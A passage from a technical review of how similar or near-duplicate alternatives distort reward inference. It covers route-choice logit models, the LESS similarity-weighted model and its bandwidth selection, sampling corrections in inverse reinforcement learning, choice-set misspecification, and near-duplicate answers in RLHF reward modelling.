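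*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) has the same difficulty. Its model adds a penalty at each junction for the number of options there, which lowers the value of routes that pass through many forks. If the penalty equals (log n)/β, it cancels the bonus for n equally good continuations. The left path then has probability 1/2 when the first turn separates left from right, but only 1/6 in the tree where it shares a stretch with two right-hand paths. The action-level model gives the same probabilities, and Ziebart and colleagues rejected that model because its probabilities depend on where the paths branch.

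### Fit on recorded trips

Mai and colleagues compared ordinary and nested recursive logit, each with and without link size in the reward, using 1,832 trips through a network of 7,459 links in Borlänge, Sweden. The reward also depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and the number of links. For the nested models, they could not estimate a separate noise level for every link, so they made the noise level a function of the link's travel time, its link size and the number of links leading out of it.

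Link size and nesting both improved the fit significantly, and the model with both fitted best. To test prediction, Mai and colleagues split the trips at random 40 times, each time fitting the models to 80% of the trips and calculating the average log probability of the rest. Link size and nesting both improved prediction too, and the differences between the models were nearly the same in every split.

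This is good evidence that the corrected models describe the Borlänge trips better, but weaker evidence that they do so by handling near-duplicate routes correctly. Nested recursive logit lets the noise vary across the network, which could improve the fit for other reasons. The estimated noise is lower on links with many exits, perhaps because drivers pay more attention at large junctions. Tran and colleagues warn that random splits are often too easy a test, because trips by the same traveller or to the same destination can end up in both the training and test data. Closing a road and checking which routes gain drivers would test more directly how well the models handle overlap.

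Physical overlap may also miss some of the similarity that drivers perceive. *Capturing Correlation in Route Choice Models using Subnetworks* (Frejinger and Bierlaire, 2006) defines similarity by a simplified network of main roads that drivers can easily identify. Routes that use the same main road share a noise term. On GPS data from Borlänge, this model fitted significantly better than path-size logit or the plain softmax.

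### Overlap in current IRL route models

Most of these corrections have not spread beyond the choice models that transport researchers designed them for. The August 2026 review by Tran and colleagues lists path size, subnetworks, correlated noise and mixed logit for models that work from a list of routes, and nested recursive logit and its generalisations for models that work link by link. The advances it describes in IRL are neural networks that let the reward depend on context, and methods for compressing road graphs with hundreds of millions of states. In Zimmermann and Frejinger's comparison of recursive models, maximum-entropy IRL and ordinary recursive logit are among those that do not allow correlation between routes.

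A more flexible reward does not remove the problem, because the maximum-entropy model still counts every route as a separate option. A neural network could learn a penalty for overlap if link size were one of its inputs, but travel times and road types alone give it no direct information about how many routes share a link. Better predictions don't show that the overlap has been corrected either. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* uses path-size logit and recursive logit as baselines for its neural reward, but a neural model could beat both by describing the roads better while still overcounting similar routes.

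Tran and colleagues recommend duplicating a link and checking how a model's predictions change. Suppose the last tenth of the left path is split into two identical parallel links, while the rewards of all routes stay equal. In ordinary recursive logit and maximum-entropy IRL, the left path now counts as two paths, and the probability of going left rises from 0.25 to 0.40. With a path-size correction, it rises only from 0.45 to 0.48. A model that fully corrected for the duplicate would leave the probability unchanged.

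*A perturbed utility route choice model* builds overlap into the model from the start. It represents a trip as a flow through the network. The traveller chooses how much flow to send along each link, with a penalty that discourages sending everything along one route. Routes become closer substitutes the more they overlap, and absurd routes can have a probability of exactly zero. But different mixtures of routes can produce the same flows, so, as Tran and colleagues point out, the flows may not be enough to determine which routes people took or the reward behind them.

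All these corrections apply to any behaviour that an analyst can describe as a walk through a network of states, such as moves between the squares of a grid. They work less well for continuous movement. Two neighbouring paths across a room may never touch between start and goal, so they share no links and each has a path size of 1. Dividing the floor into squares can make them overlap but brings back the sharp boundaries of nested logit, since paths on either side of a grid line still share no links.

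## The LESS model: discounting trajectories that resemble many others

Bobu and colleagues designed a correction for continuous movement called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections). It divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the sum of that trajectory's similarities to all the trajectories in the choice set.

### From the attribute rule to a kernel

LESS starts from the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, in which a person first chooses an attribute and then chooses among the options that have it. Bobu and colleagues treat a trajectory's complete list of features as its attribute, so each trajectory has exactly one. The value of an attribute is its exponentiated reward. For a finite choice set, the rule becomes

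P(τ) = [exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(f))] × [1 / n(τ)]

where the sum runs over the distinct feature lists f in the choice set, and n(τ) is the number of trajectories that have the same features as τ. If three trajectories have identical features, each gets a third of the probability that one of them would get alone. Bobu and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the reward depends only on the features, so trajectories with the same features are equivalent for practical purposes.

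In continuous space, n(τ) is almost always 1, which would leave the ordinary softmax. LESS therefore replaces this count with a sum of gradual similarities:

s(τ, τ′) = exp(−‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ²)

w(τ) = 1 / Σ s(τ, τ′)

P(τ) = w(τ) exp(βR(τ)) / Σ w(τ′) exp(βR(τ′))

Here ‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖ is the distance between the two trajectories' feature lists, and the bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. This bell-shaped function, called a Gaussian kernel, gives identical trajectories a similarity of 1, trajectories one bandwidth apart 0.61, and trajectories two bandwidths apart 0.14. Other kernels would also work, provided that similarity is symmetric, never negative, and highest between a trajectory and itself. The full model integrates over all possible trajectories, but in practice the analyst uses a finite sample.

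*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes LESS as a two-stage choice, first of a feature list and then of a trajectory. This is accurate for the version with exact matches. When similarity is gradual, the two stages no longer give probabilities that add up to one, so the analyst has to rescale them, which produces a single softmax with option weights. This softmax has the same form as C-logit with c and γ set to 1, but it measures similarity by shared features instead of shared road.

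To infer a reward with LESS, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Sample a set of trajectories and calculate their features.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair, and from these the weight of each trajectory.
3. For each candidate reward, calculate the weighted normaliser and the probability of the demonstration.
4. Update the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

The weights do not depend on the reward, so the analyst calculates them once for a given choice set. With 1,000 trajectories, this takes about 500,000 pairwise comparisons. After that, each candidate reward needs a sum of 1,000 terms, as in the Boltzmann model. To predict behaviour, the analyst averages the LESS probabilities over the posterior.

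### Which features make two paths alike

Bobu and colleagues give the left path round the obstacle a probability of 1/2 and each of the three right-hand paths 1/6. This result depends on the choice of features. If the only features were length and distance from the obstacle, and all four paths were equal in both, LESS would treat them as duplicates and give each a probability of 1/4, as in the Boltzmann model.

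The analyst gets 1/2 only by including a feature that separates left from right, even if the person does not care which side they take. The argument that trajectories with the same features are equivalent is therefore incomplete. Two trajectories can be equally good and still be different options to the person, just as a pony and a bicycle are. Bobu and colleagues allow for this by letting similarity depend on any features, including the whole trajectory. The analyst then has to choose features for similarity as well as for the reward.

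### How the bandwidth changes the answer

Suppose the similarity feature is how far to the right of the obstacle each path passes. The left path is at −1 metre, and the right-hand paths are at 1, 1.1 and 1.2 metres. The table gives the probability of going left when all four rewards are equal. It also gives the odds that left is better after a left demonstration, for the two candidate rewards used earlier. Those odds were 4.35 with Boltzmann weights and 2.72 with equal cluster weights.

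| Bandwidth σ (metres) | Probability of going left | Odds that left is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 4.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 3.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 2.75 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 4.33 |

LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model when the bandwidth is very small or very large. At a very small bandwidth each path resembles only itself, so every similarity sum is 1, and at a very large one each path resembles all four, so every sum is 4. Either way the weights are equal and cancel. This holds for any finite sample of trajectories with different features. LESS corrects for crowding only when the bandwidth is larger than the differences within a cluster and smaller than those between clusters.

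With a suitable bandwidth, LESS handles cases where merging fails. In the earlier example of 41 parallel paths 5 centimetres apart, merging neighbours turned the whole row into one option. LESS with a bandwidth of 5 centimetres gives the row a total weight of about 17, equivalent to about 17 separate options. If the analyst lists a path every 2.5 centimetres instead, the row has 81 paths but its total weight is still about 17. In the Boltzmann model, the finer list would nearly double the row's weight.

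### A selection rule with no maximum

Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically, by a method called kernel density estimation. They treat the similarity sums as an estimate of how densely the sampled trajectories fill the space of features, and look for the σ that makes the sample most probable. For this purpose they divide each similarity by σ√(2π), which turns the kernel into a normal density. The quantity to maximise is

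score(σ) = Σ log [Σ s(τ, τ′) / (σ√(2π))]

where both sums run over the whole sample.

The inner sum includes the similarity of each trajectory to itself, which is always 1. For n trajectories, the score is therefore at least

−n log(σ√(2π))

and this grows without limit as σ approaches zero. For the four paths, the score is 7.4 at σ = 0.1, 14.7 at σ = 0.01 and 24.0 at σ = 0.001. The formula has no maximum, and a program that follows it literally will make the bandwidth as small as it can, which returns the Boltzmann model. The conference version of the paper has the same formula.

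The reported experiments may still be correct. LESS and the Boltzmann model gave different results in them, so the bandwidths cannot have been close to zero unless many trajectories had identical features. The project page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior*, lists a recorded talk but no code, so it is unclear how Bobu, Scobee and colleagues avoided the problem.

The usual repair is to leave each trajectory out of its own sum:

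score(σ) = Σ log [Σ s(τ, τ′) / ((n − 1) σ√(2π))], with τ′ ≠ τ in the inner sum

A tiny bandwidth now scores badly, because any trajectory without an exact duplicate appears to have no others near it. If every trajectory in the sample has an exact duplicate, a tiny bandwidth scores well again, so the analyst should remove duplicates before choosing σ.

For the four paths, the repaired score is highest when σ is about 1.2 metres, which gives the left path a probability of 0.39. A smaller bandwidth would make the left path look extremely improbable, because it is 2 metres from its nearest neighbour. The repair produces a usable bandwidth, but the model still does not count the three right-hand paths as a single option.

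The printed formula also divides by σ√(2π) regardless of the number of features, but a normal density over k features requires dividing by (σ√(2π))^k. For two trajectories a distance d apart, the corrected score is highest when the bandwidth σ is d/√k, so using the one-feature formula with three features makes the bandwidth about 1.7 times as large as it should be.

Even a correct density estimate describes the analyst's sample. As the sample grows, the best bandwidth for estimating its density shrinks, but the person's ability to tell two paths apart stays the same. Fitting σ to people's choices would be better, but this takes more than one menu because the probability of going left rises and then falls as σ increases. In the table, a share of about 0.39 fits a bandwidth of 0.1 metres almost as well as one of 1.2 metres. Menus in which the right-hand paths lie closer together or further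 apart would distinguish these two bandwidths.

### Units, and what happens when copies are added

The kernel adds up differences across features, so their units matter. Suppose the three right-hand paths are at 1 metre and have lengths of 5, 5.1 and 5.2 metres, while the left path is at −1 metre and has a length of 5.1 metres. With both features in metres and a bandwidth σ of 0.5, the left path's probability is 0.49. If only length is converted to centimetres, the right-hand paths differ from each other by 10 or 20 units, but the left path differs from the middle right-hand path by only 2. No bandwidth can raise the left path's probability above 0.25 in that case.

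If the analyst rescales every feature by the same factor, a bandwidth chosen from the sample changes by that factor too, and the probabilities stay the same. The probabilities do depend on the size of the features relative to each other. Dividing each feature by its spread in the sample removes the arbitrary units, but people don't necessarily notice a feature that varies a lot.

Rescaling a feature nonlinearly changes the predictions of LESS, even when it is the only feature. When the sample is large and the bandwidth is small but still covers many trajectories, the similarity sum for a trajectory is proportional to the density of trajectories near its feature value. Dividing by this sum cancels the density, so LESS approaches a softmax in which equal ranges of the feature count equally. For example, if all rewards are equal and the feature is length, a path is as likely to be between 1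 and 2 metres long as between 2 and 3 metres. If the feature is the logarithm of length, the shorter range is 1.7 times as likely. LESS therefore stops depending on how densely the analyst samples trajectories, but its results still depend on how the analyst measures the features.

LESS also fails a strict version of the copying test. Take two equally good paths that lie 2.15 bandwidths apart, which gives them a similarity of 0.1. Each starts with a probability of 0.5, and adding exact copies of the first should leave the second at 0.5. But each copy adds 0.1 to the second path's similarity sum, so its probability falls to 0.34 when there are ten versions of the first path and 0.08 when there are a hundred. The Boltzmann model does worse, with 0.09 and 0.01, but LESS is fully protected against copies only when the similarity between clusters is practically zero.

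### The online study

To test whether people choose as LESS predicts, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded three. Participants chose a path across a grid from a start to a goal, with instructions to keep it short and avoid an obstacle.

People may have a preference for one side, so Bobu and colleagues included a control group to measure it. The 40 people in this group chose between one path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. The other 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right that were similar to the one already there.

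The control group makes it possible to predict the second result without knowing the rewards. In the Boltzmann model, each added path is as likely as the original right-hand path, so the share going left should be

0.475 / (0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 0.23

If people treat the three right-hand paths as one, as LESS assumes for exact duplicates, the share going left should stay at 47.5%. In the experiment, it was 41%.

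This is much closer to the LESS prediction. If the true share were 23%, the chance of 15 or more people out of 37 going left would be only about 1.4%. However, the 23% is itself an estimate from 40 people, and the result is less decisive after allowing for chance in both groups. The best estimate is then that the three right-hand paths count as 1.3 options, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 3.3, which includes both the LESS value of 1 and the Boltzmann value of 3.

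The positive evidence for LESS is weaker still. The lack of a significant difference from the predicted 47.5% could reflect a small sample, so Bobu and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether a result lies within a chosen margin of the prediction. Their margin was wide. With 37 people and an observed share of 41%, such a test can succeed at the 5% level only if the margin is at least 20 percentage points, which would accept a true share as low as 27%, not far above the Boltzmann prediction.

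A partial discount would fit the observed shares better than either model. In nested logit, three equally good paths in a nest count as 3^λ options. The odds of going left fell from 0.475/0.525 in the control group to 0.41/0.59 in the other group, a factor of 1.30, and 3^λ = 1.30 gives a λ of about 0.24. LESS can produce the same result if the analyst raises each similarity sum to a power c, as C-logit does. With c at 0.76, the three right-hand paths count as 1.30 options. But these data cannot establish that the discount is partial, because distinguishing 1.3 options from 1 with reasonable reliability would take roughly 900 people in each group.

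The study also does not test the kernel. The prediction of 47.5% follows from any model that treats the right-hand paths as exact duplicates and the left path as entirely different, including nested logit with λ near 0 and the original attribute rule. Testing the kernel would require varying how far apart the right-hand paths are and checking whether the share going left changes as the Gaussian formula predicts. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the task was simple and call for studies in more realistic settings, which are difficult because nobody knows the person's true reward.

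### Simulated demonstrators

In simulation, the analyst knows the true reward and can check the inference against it. Bobu and colleagues used eight true reward functions and 150 random seeds. They generated demonstrations from either LESS or the Boltzmann model, then inferred the reward with each model, which gives four combinations. They measured success by the posterior probability of the true reward, averaged over the seeds.

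In the simulations, inference did better with whichever model, LESS or Boltzmann, had generated the demonstrations. An analyst will therefore draw worse conclusions by discounting similar trajectories when the person treats them as separate options, and also by failing to discount them when the person does. Which error is more likely in practice depends on how people choose, and the online study provides the relevant evidence.

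The matching model should have some advantage. If the analyst scores each inference by the logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward, and the prior is correct, no other model can do better on average than the one that produced the data. This does not hold for the average posterior probability itself, which can favour an overconfident model.

For example, suppose that a person choosing among the four paths really follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and that the two candidate rewards are equally likely. Inference with the Boltzmann model then gives the true reward an average posterior probability of 0.581, while inference with equal cluster weights gives it 0.585. The average is slightly higher for the wrong model, but the logarithmic score correctly ranks the Boltzmann model higher. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic score in future comparisons.

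In simulations with several demonstrations, the ones in sparse regions of feature space had the most influence on inference under the Boltzmann model, as in the earlier calculation with one walk on each side of the obstacle.

Bobu and colleagues also left some of the relevant features out of the inference, and LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model did. Missing features could especially harm LESS because it uses features to measure similarity as well as reward, so two trajectories that differ only in a missing feature are treated as duplicates. Bobu and colleagues leave open whether LESS is not much affected by missing features or kept an advantage it already had in the simulations with all the features. They also tested LESS on demonstrations that people gave with a real robot arm, where its advantage depended on the number of sampled trajectories and demonstrations.

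### Work since 2020

The LESS paper won a best paper award at the 2020 International Conference on Human-Robot Interaction, but LESS has not replaced the Boltzmann model. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested it on new human choices or corrected its bandwidth rule.

Bobu's doctoral dissertation, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), has a chapter on LESS. It is mainly about helping robots learn the features that matter to a particular person. One of its methods, similarity-based implicit representation learning, uses people's judgements of which behaviours are similar. An analyst could use such judgements to choose the features in LESS, instead of assuming that the features that determine the reward also determine which behaviours people see as similar.

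Current work on reward inference still uses the unweighted softmax. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which selects environments and feedback that constrain the reward as much as possible, applies it to both demonstrations and comparisons. The paper also considers the limit of a very large β, where a demonstration means that the demonstrated trajectory is at least as good as every alternative. Crowding does no harm in that limit, because duplicating an alternative only repeats an existing constraint, but the analyst has to assume that the person makes no mistakes.

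*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) has a structure closer to nested logit. It applies one Boltzmann model to the choice of a strategy and another to the way the person carries it out, with a separate rationality parameter for each. A robot could then represent "go right" as one strategy with many possible versions. A strategy can still benefit from having many versions, because the model assumes that people prefer strategies they can carry out reliably to ones that work well in only one lucky version.

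A serious objection to discounting all similar trajectories is that having many of them can be part of what makes an option attractive. A person carrying a full cup of coffee may choose a wide gap over a narrow one because a small wobble in the wide gap still leaves them on a good path. LESS can represent this only if the reward includes a feature such as room for error. Without one, it will discount the paths through the wide gap and may attribute the choice to some other reason.

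Pitis recommends nested logit itself for actions with near-duplicates. Nested logit allows a partial discount, for which the online study gives tentative evidence, while LESS in its original form does not allow one for exact duplicates. However, nested logit still needs sharp boundaries between groups of trajectories.

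## Sampling the alternatives when they cannot all be listed

A robot arm with seven joints can carry a mug across a table in infinitely many ways, so nobody can add up the exponentiated rewards of all of them to get the normaliser. Analysts instead estimate it from a sample of trajectories. The sample takes the place of the choice set, so an uneven sample can create crowding that the real options do not have.

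Suppose there is equal room on both sides of an obstacle and the person likes both sides equally. The sampler makes random changes to a path that starts on the right, and 90 of its 100 samples stay on the right. A softmax over the sample then gives the probability of going left as

10 / (10 + 90) = 0.10

although the correct softmax answer is 0.5. The inference goes wrong too. With the two candidate rewards used earlier, a left demonstration gives odds of 5.91 that left is better, and a right demonstration gives odds of only 1.25 that right is better. Both should be 2.72. Drawing more samples does not help, because 10,000 samples from the same program would still give a probability of about 0.10.

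### Dividing by the sampling probability

The standard remedy is importance weighting, which divides each sample's exponentiated reward by q(τ), the probability density with which the sampler produces that trajectory:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(βR(τ)) / q(τ)

Here M is the number of samples. In the example, the sampler is nine times as likely to produce any particular right-hand path as any particular left-hand one, so each left-hand sample counts nine times as much. The probability of going left returns to 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that this estimate is unbiased as long as the sampler can produce every trajectory.

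An unbiased estimate is right on average, but an estimate from a single sample can be far off. The number of left-hand paths among the 100 will typically vary between about 7 and 13, so the weighted prediction will typically vary between about 0.40 and 0.57. If the sampler went left only 1% of the time, 37% of such samples would contain no left-hand paths, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

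Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used these weights to infer rewards without a model of the environment. They start from a baseline distribution Q over trajectories and look for the distribution closest to it that matches the demonstrator's average features, within a margin for sampling error. The solution is

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

Q is the probability U of the actions under a baseline policy multiplied by the probability of the environment's responses to those actions. If the analyst samples trajectories by running another policy π, the environment's part appears in both Q and the sampling probability q. It cancels in the ratio Q/q, so each sample gets the weight U(τ)/π(τ). In a simulated 50 × 50 grid, the method learned a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and ten random trajectories.

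The weights remove the effect of π, but the baseline stays in the model as an option weight. A baseline that picks every action with equal probability gives all action sequences of the same length equal weight, so it does not correct for crowding. Suppose instead that one path goes left and three go right. A baseline that first picks left or right with equal probability, then picks evenly among the paths on that side, would give the left path a weight of 1/2 and each right-hand path 1/6. An analyst could correct for crowding this way, but only if the baseline's first step separates the groups that the person has in mind.

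### Improving the sampler during learning

For a given reward, the best sampler produces trajectories in proportion to exp(βR), so every weighted sample has the same value, Z. The analyst does not yet know the reward, so Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improve the reward and the sampler in turn. The robot generates trajectories with its current controller. The algorithm updates the reward using all the samples so far, then improves the controller under the new reward. Because the samples come from several controllers, the algorithm divides each sample's exp(βR) by the average of the controllers' densities for that sample.

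Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to the sample when they work with small batches. Without this, fitting often failed because the algorithm could keep raising the reward of the demonstrations without raising the normaliser.

Finn and colleagues checked the weights on 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. With the weights, the method came close to that distribution. Without them, it found roughly the right average trajectory but greatly overestimated how much the trajectories vary. On a real robot, guided cost learning put a dish into a rack in every trial, while relative-entropy IRL never did. In a pouring task, guided cost learning got about 85% of the almonds into a cup, and relative-entropy IRL got 10%. Task success is weaker evidence than the distribution check that the learned reward is correct. When Finn and colleagues trained a new pouring controller from scratch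 on the learned reward, it got only 34% of the almonds into the cup.

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still estimates the normaliser with importance weights. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, use a much shorter sum over the demonstration and a few trajectories that were optimal under earlier guesses at the reward. In their simulations of a point moving round obstacles, they kept only the latest of these trajectories. They warn that samples drawn close to a demonstration may not include informative alternatives, and that any small set can leave out trajectories more probable than the demonstration. Their algorithm therefore accepts a new reward only if the best trajectory under it moves closer to the demonstration, in features or in cost. This works for finding a reward that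 reproduces a nearly perfect demonstration, but such a short sum does not estimate the full normaliser, so the analyst cannot use it to judge how confident to be.

### The economists' version

Economists face the same problem when people choose among thousands of homes or destinations. *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* (Dekker and Bansal, 2021) describes a correction that McFadden published in 1978. The analyst draws a smaller set D that must include the chosen option, and adds ln π(D|j) to the exponent of each option j in D, where π(D|j) is the probability of drawing D if j had been chosen. If the analyst includes each unchosen option independently, with its own probability p, this amounts to dividing each option's exponentiated reward by that option's p, as in importance weighting. If every eligible set is equally likely, the corrections are equal and cancel.

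McFadden proved that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the number of observed choices grows, even if each sampled set is small. This result is of little use to an analyst with only one demonstration. Dekker and Bansal show that, when the number of observed choices is limited, equal sampling probabilities are enough to minimise the expected loss of information over the whole posterior. Samplers that favour likely options have no such guarantee. But equal sampling mostly draws options nobody would choose, so it may need an impractically large sample.

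They also cite a rule of thumb that the sample should contain at least an eighth of the options, and preferably a quarter. This rule can't be met for a robot arm, because it has infinitely many options and any finite sample is a negligible fraction of them. McFadden's result also assumes that softmax is the correct model. Nested logit needs a further correction, because a sample that leaves out part of a nest gives the wrong value for the whole nest.

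### Dividing by feature density

Importance weighting recovers the softmax over the full space of trajectories, including any crowding in that space. If the right has three times as much room as the left, and the person likes all the paths equally, the correctly weighted probability of going left is 0.25. A better sampler only estimates this probability more precisely.

LESS divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to the others. The division corrects for this crowding and for the crowding that the sampler adds, and the analyst does not need to know q, the sampler's probability of drawing each trajectory. This helps when the samples come from a planning program whose probabilities nobody can calculate.

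The table gives the predicted probability of going left when 90 of 100 samples go right and all rewards are equal. The predictions apply when paths on the same side have nearly the same features and paths on different sides have clearly different features.

| Weight on each sample | Equal room on both sides | Three times as much room on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Importance weight | 0.50 | 0.25 |
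| Feature-density weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both weights multiplied | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The last row shows a mistake an analyst could easily make. The feature density of the sample already reflects the sampler's preference for the right, so dividing by q as well corrects for that preference twice. To use importance weights with LESS, the analyst has to include them in the similarity sums too, so that each neighbour counts in proportion to 1/q.

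Which of the two middle rows is correct depends on whether the person treats the right-hand paths as one option.

### Twelve people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample matters in practice. They asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug in three household tasks. Participants had to keep the mug close to the table in the first task, away from a laptop in the second, and away from their own body in the third. The reward's three features were the relevant distance, one of the other two distances, and a measure of how fast the arm moved.

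For each task, Bobu and colleagues drew ten sets each of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories. They inferred the reward from each person's demonstration with every set, using both LESS and the Boltzmann model. This gave ten posteriors for each combination of person, task, model and sample size. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much those ten posteriors differed from one another.

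On the laptop task, the posteriors from LESS varied significantly less than those from the Boltzmann model with 10, 30 or 100 trajectories. With 300 or 1,000, the models did not differ detectably. LESS also did better overall on the table task. On the third task, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 trajectories, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that these demonstrations were more ambiguous. In one example from the table task, two sets of 100 trajectories led both models to the same most probable reward, but the Boltzmann model was much more confident with one set than with the other.

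The paper describes no importance weights for the Boltzmann model. Its results are therefore evidence that LESS is less sensitive to the sample than a plain softmax over the sampled trajectories, but not that LESS would outperform a properly weighted softmax.

When Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations of a task, the result reversed, and the posteriors varied more under LESS than under the Boltzmann model. They attribute this to the Boltzmann model over-learning from demonstrations in sparse regions. With one demonstration, the posterior depends on whether the sample happens to put it in a sparse or a crowded region. With all 12, some are likely to be in sparse regions whatever the sample, and these dominate the inference. As long as they support the same reward, the posterior changes little from one sample to the next.

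If all 12 demonstrations share a choice set, the likelihood contains the normaliser 12 times, so a sampling error that multiplies the odds between two rewards by 1.1 for one demonstration multiplies them by 3.1 for all 12. This would move a posterior probability of 50% to 76% but would hardly change one of 99.9%, so an overconfident model can appear more stable than a cautious one.

Consistent inferences are not necessarily accurate. A model with β at zero, for example, is perfectly consistent because it learns nothing from any demonstration. Bobu and colleagues could not measure accuracy directly because nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so they leave open whether LESS is less accurate with pooled demonstrations or only less consistent. The participants' instructions would allow a partial check of accuracy. On the laptop task, for example, a good posterior should favour rewards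 that increase with distance from the laptop.

### Options the person never considered

Even a perfect estimate of the normaliser can be misleading if the sampler covers the wrong set of options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

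Someone who goes right without having noticed the left path reveals no preference between the two. An analyst who lists one path on each side will still put the odds that they prefer the right at 2.72 to 1. If the person did consider the left path but the analyst leaves it out, the analyst makes the opposite error and learns nothing from a real choice.

Freedman and colleagues label each of these errors with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person could have chosen the best option across both lists, and B if only the robot's list contains that option. The number is 1 if the robot's list only leaves out some of the person's options, 2 if it only adds options the person did not have, and 3 if it does both. There is no B1, because class B requires the robot's list to include an option the person did not have.

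They compared the classes in four simulated grids. Paths could cross lava, and reaching a goal earned a fixed reward of 2. For each class they drew 24 random pairs of lists. The simulated person took the best path on their own list, and the robot inferred the reward with the Boltzmann model, once using the person's list and once using its own. Regret is how much true reward the robot lost by using its own list instead of the person's, so a negative number means the robot did better with its own list.

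| Class | Robot's list | Best option available to the person? | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves options out | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list usually did not affect the robot's performance. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. The effects on confidence are also only tendencies. For example, the shopper's robot has an extra option on its list but becomes too sure of its conclusion.

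A1 and A2 are exactly symmetric because swapping the two lists turns a case of A1 into a case of A2 and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if each pair of lists is as likely as its swapped version and the person would choose the same option from either list. Analysts have no reason to expect this balance in practice, since they may regularly overlook the same kinds of behaviour.

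B3 can be so harmful because the person's choice may be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person can take only two paths, both long and through lava, and chooses the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list includes this path, omits the other, and adds shorter paths with less lava. The robot therefore infers that the person likes both lava and long paths. In B2, the list includes every option the person rejected, so at least some comparisons correctly reflect the person's preferences.

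Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. Their simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. This extra path made the robot less confident than it should have been and led to a regret of 0.67.

They suggest that analysts should err towards a large choice set, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But their experiments did not vary crowding, and a larger list can easily make crowding worse. It is safer to add new kinds of behaviour to the list, and to give near-duplicates less weight if the person treats them as one option.

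### Choosing a sampler and checking the result

An analyst can put these points together as follows.

1. List the kinds of behaviour open to the person, such as passing on each side of the obstacle, and ask the person which ones they considered. Make sure that the sampler can produce all of these.
2. Mix a broad sampler with one that concentrates on trajectories that the leading candidate rewards favour. Add the demonstrations, and use the same sample for every candidate, so that some of the sampling error cancels when comparing them.
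3. Use importance weights if the person treats similar trajectories as separate options, and feature-density weights if they treat them as one. Do not simply multiply the two.
4. Start with about 100 trajectories. For importance weighting, let v be each sample's exponentiated reward divided by q, and calculate (Σv)² / Σv², the effective sample size. In the example with 90 right-hand samples and equal room on both sides, the 100 trajectories are worth only about 36 equally weighted ones. Repeat the calculation for each leading candidate, and draw more trajectories if any of the results is small.
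5. Draw ten independent samples of the chosen size and compare the posteriors. If they differ enough to change what the robot would do, double the sample size and try again.
6. Repeat the inference with a different sampler. Ten samples from a program that nearly always goes right will agree with each other, so only a sampler with different habits can reveal the bias.

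## Near-duplicate answers in human feedback for language models

A language model can answer a question in more ways than anyone could list, so its developers, like the designers of a robot arm, have to use a sample of answers to learn what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model produces a few answers to a prompt and an annotator picks the best one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer. They then tune the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

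Reward model training is based on the assumption that annotators choose by softmax, with β = 1, from the answers they are shown. Training adjusts the score R(y) of each answer y to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Most choices are between only two answers, and the probability of choosing x over y is then σ(R(x) − R(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This two-answer case is called the Bradley–Terry model.

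The annotator sees every candidate answer, so the developers know the choice set exactly and don't have to estimate the normaliser. But the set can still contain many near-duplicates. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that language models often produce a small number of messages in many versions, which differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions among the candidates depends on sampling and filtering as much as on what people like.

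### Ten paraphrases and one different answer

Pitis gives an example with eleven candidate answers of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of one message, and the eleventh says something different. Softmax gives each answer a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together get about 91%. Nested logit, with the paraphrases in one nest, would give them 76% when λ is 0.5 and close to 50% when λ is near 0.

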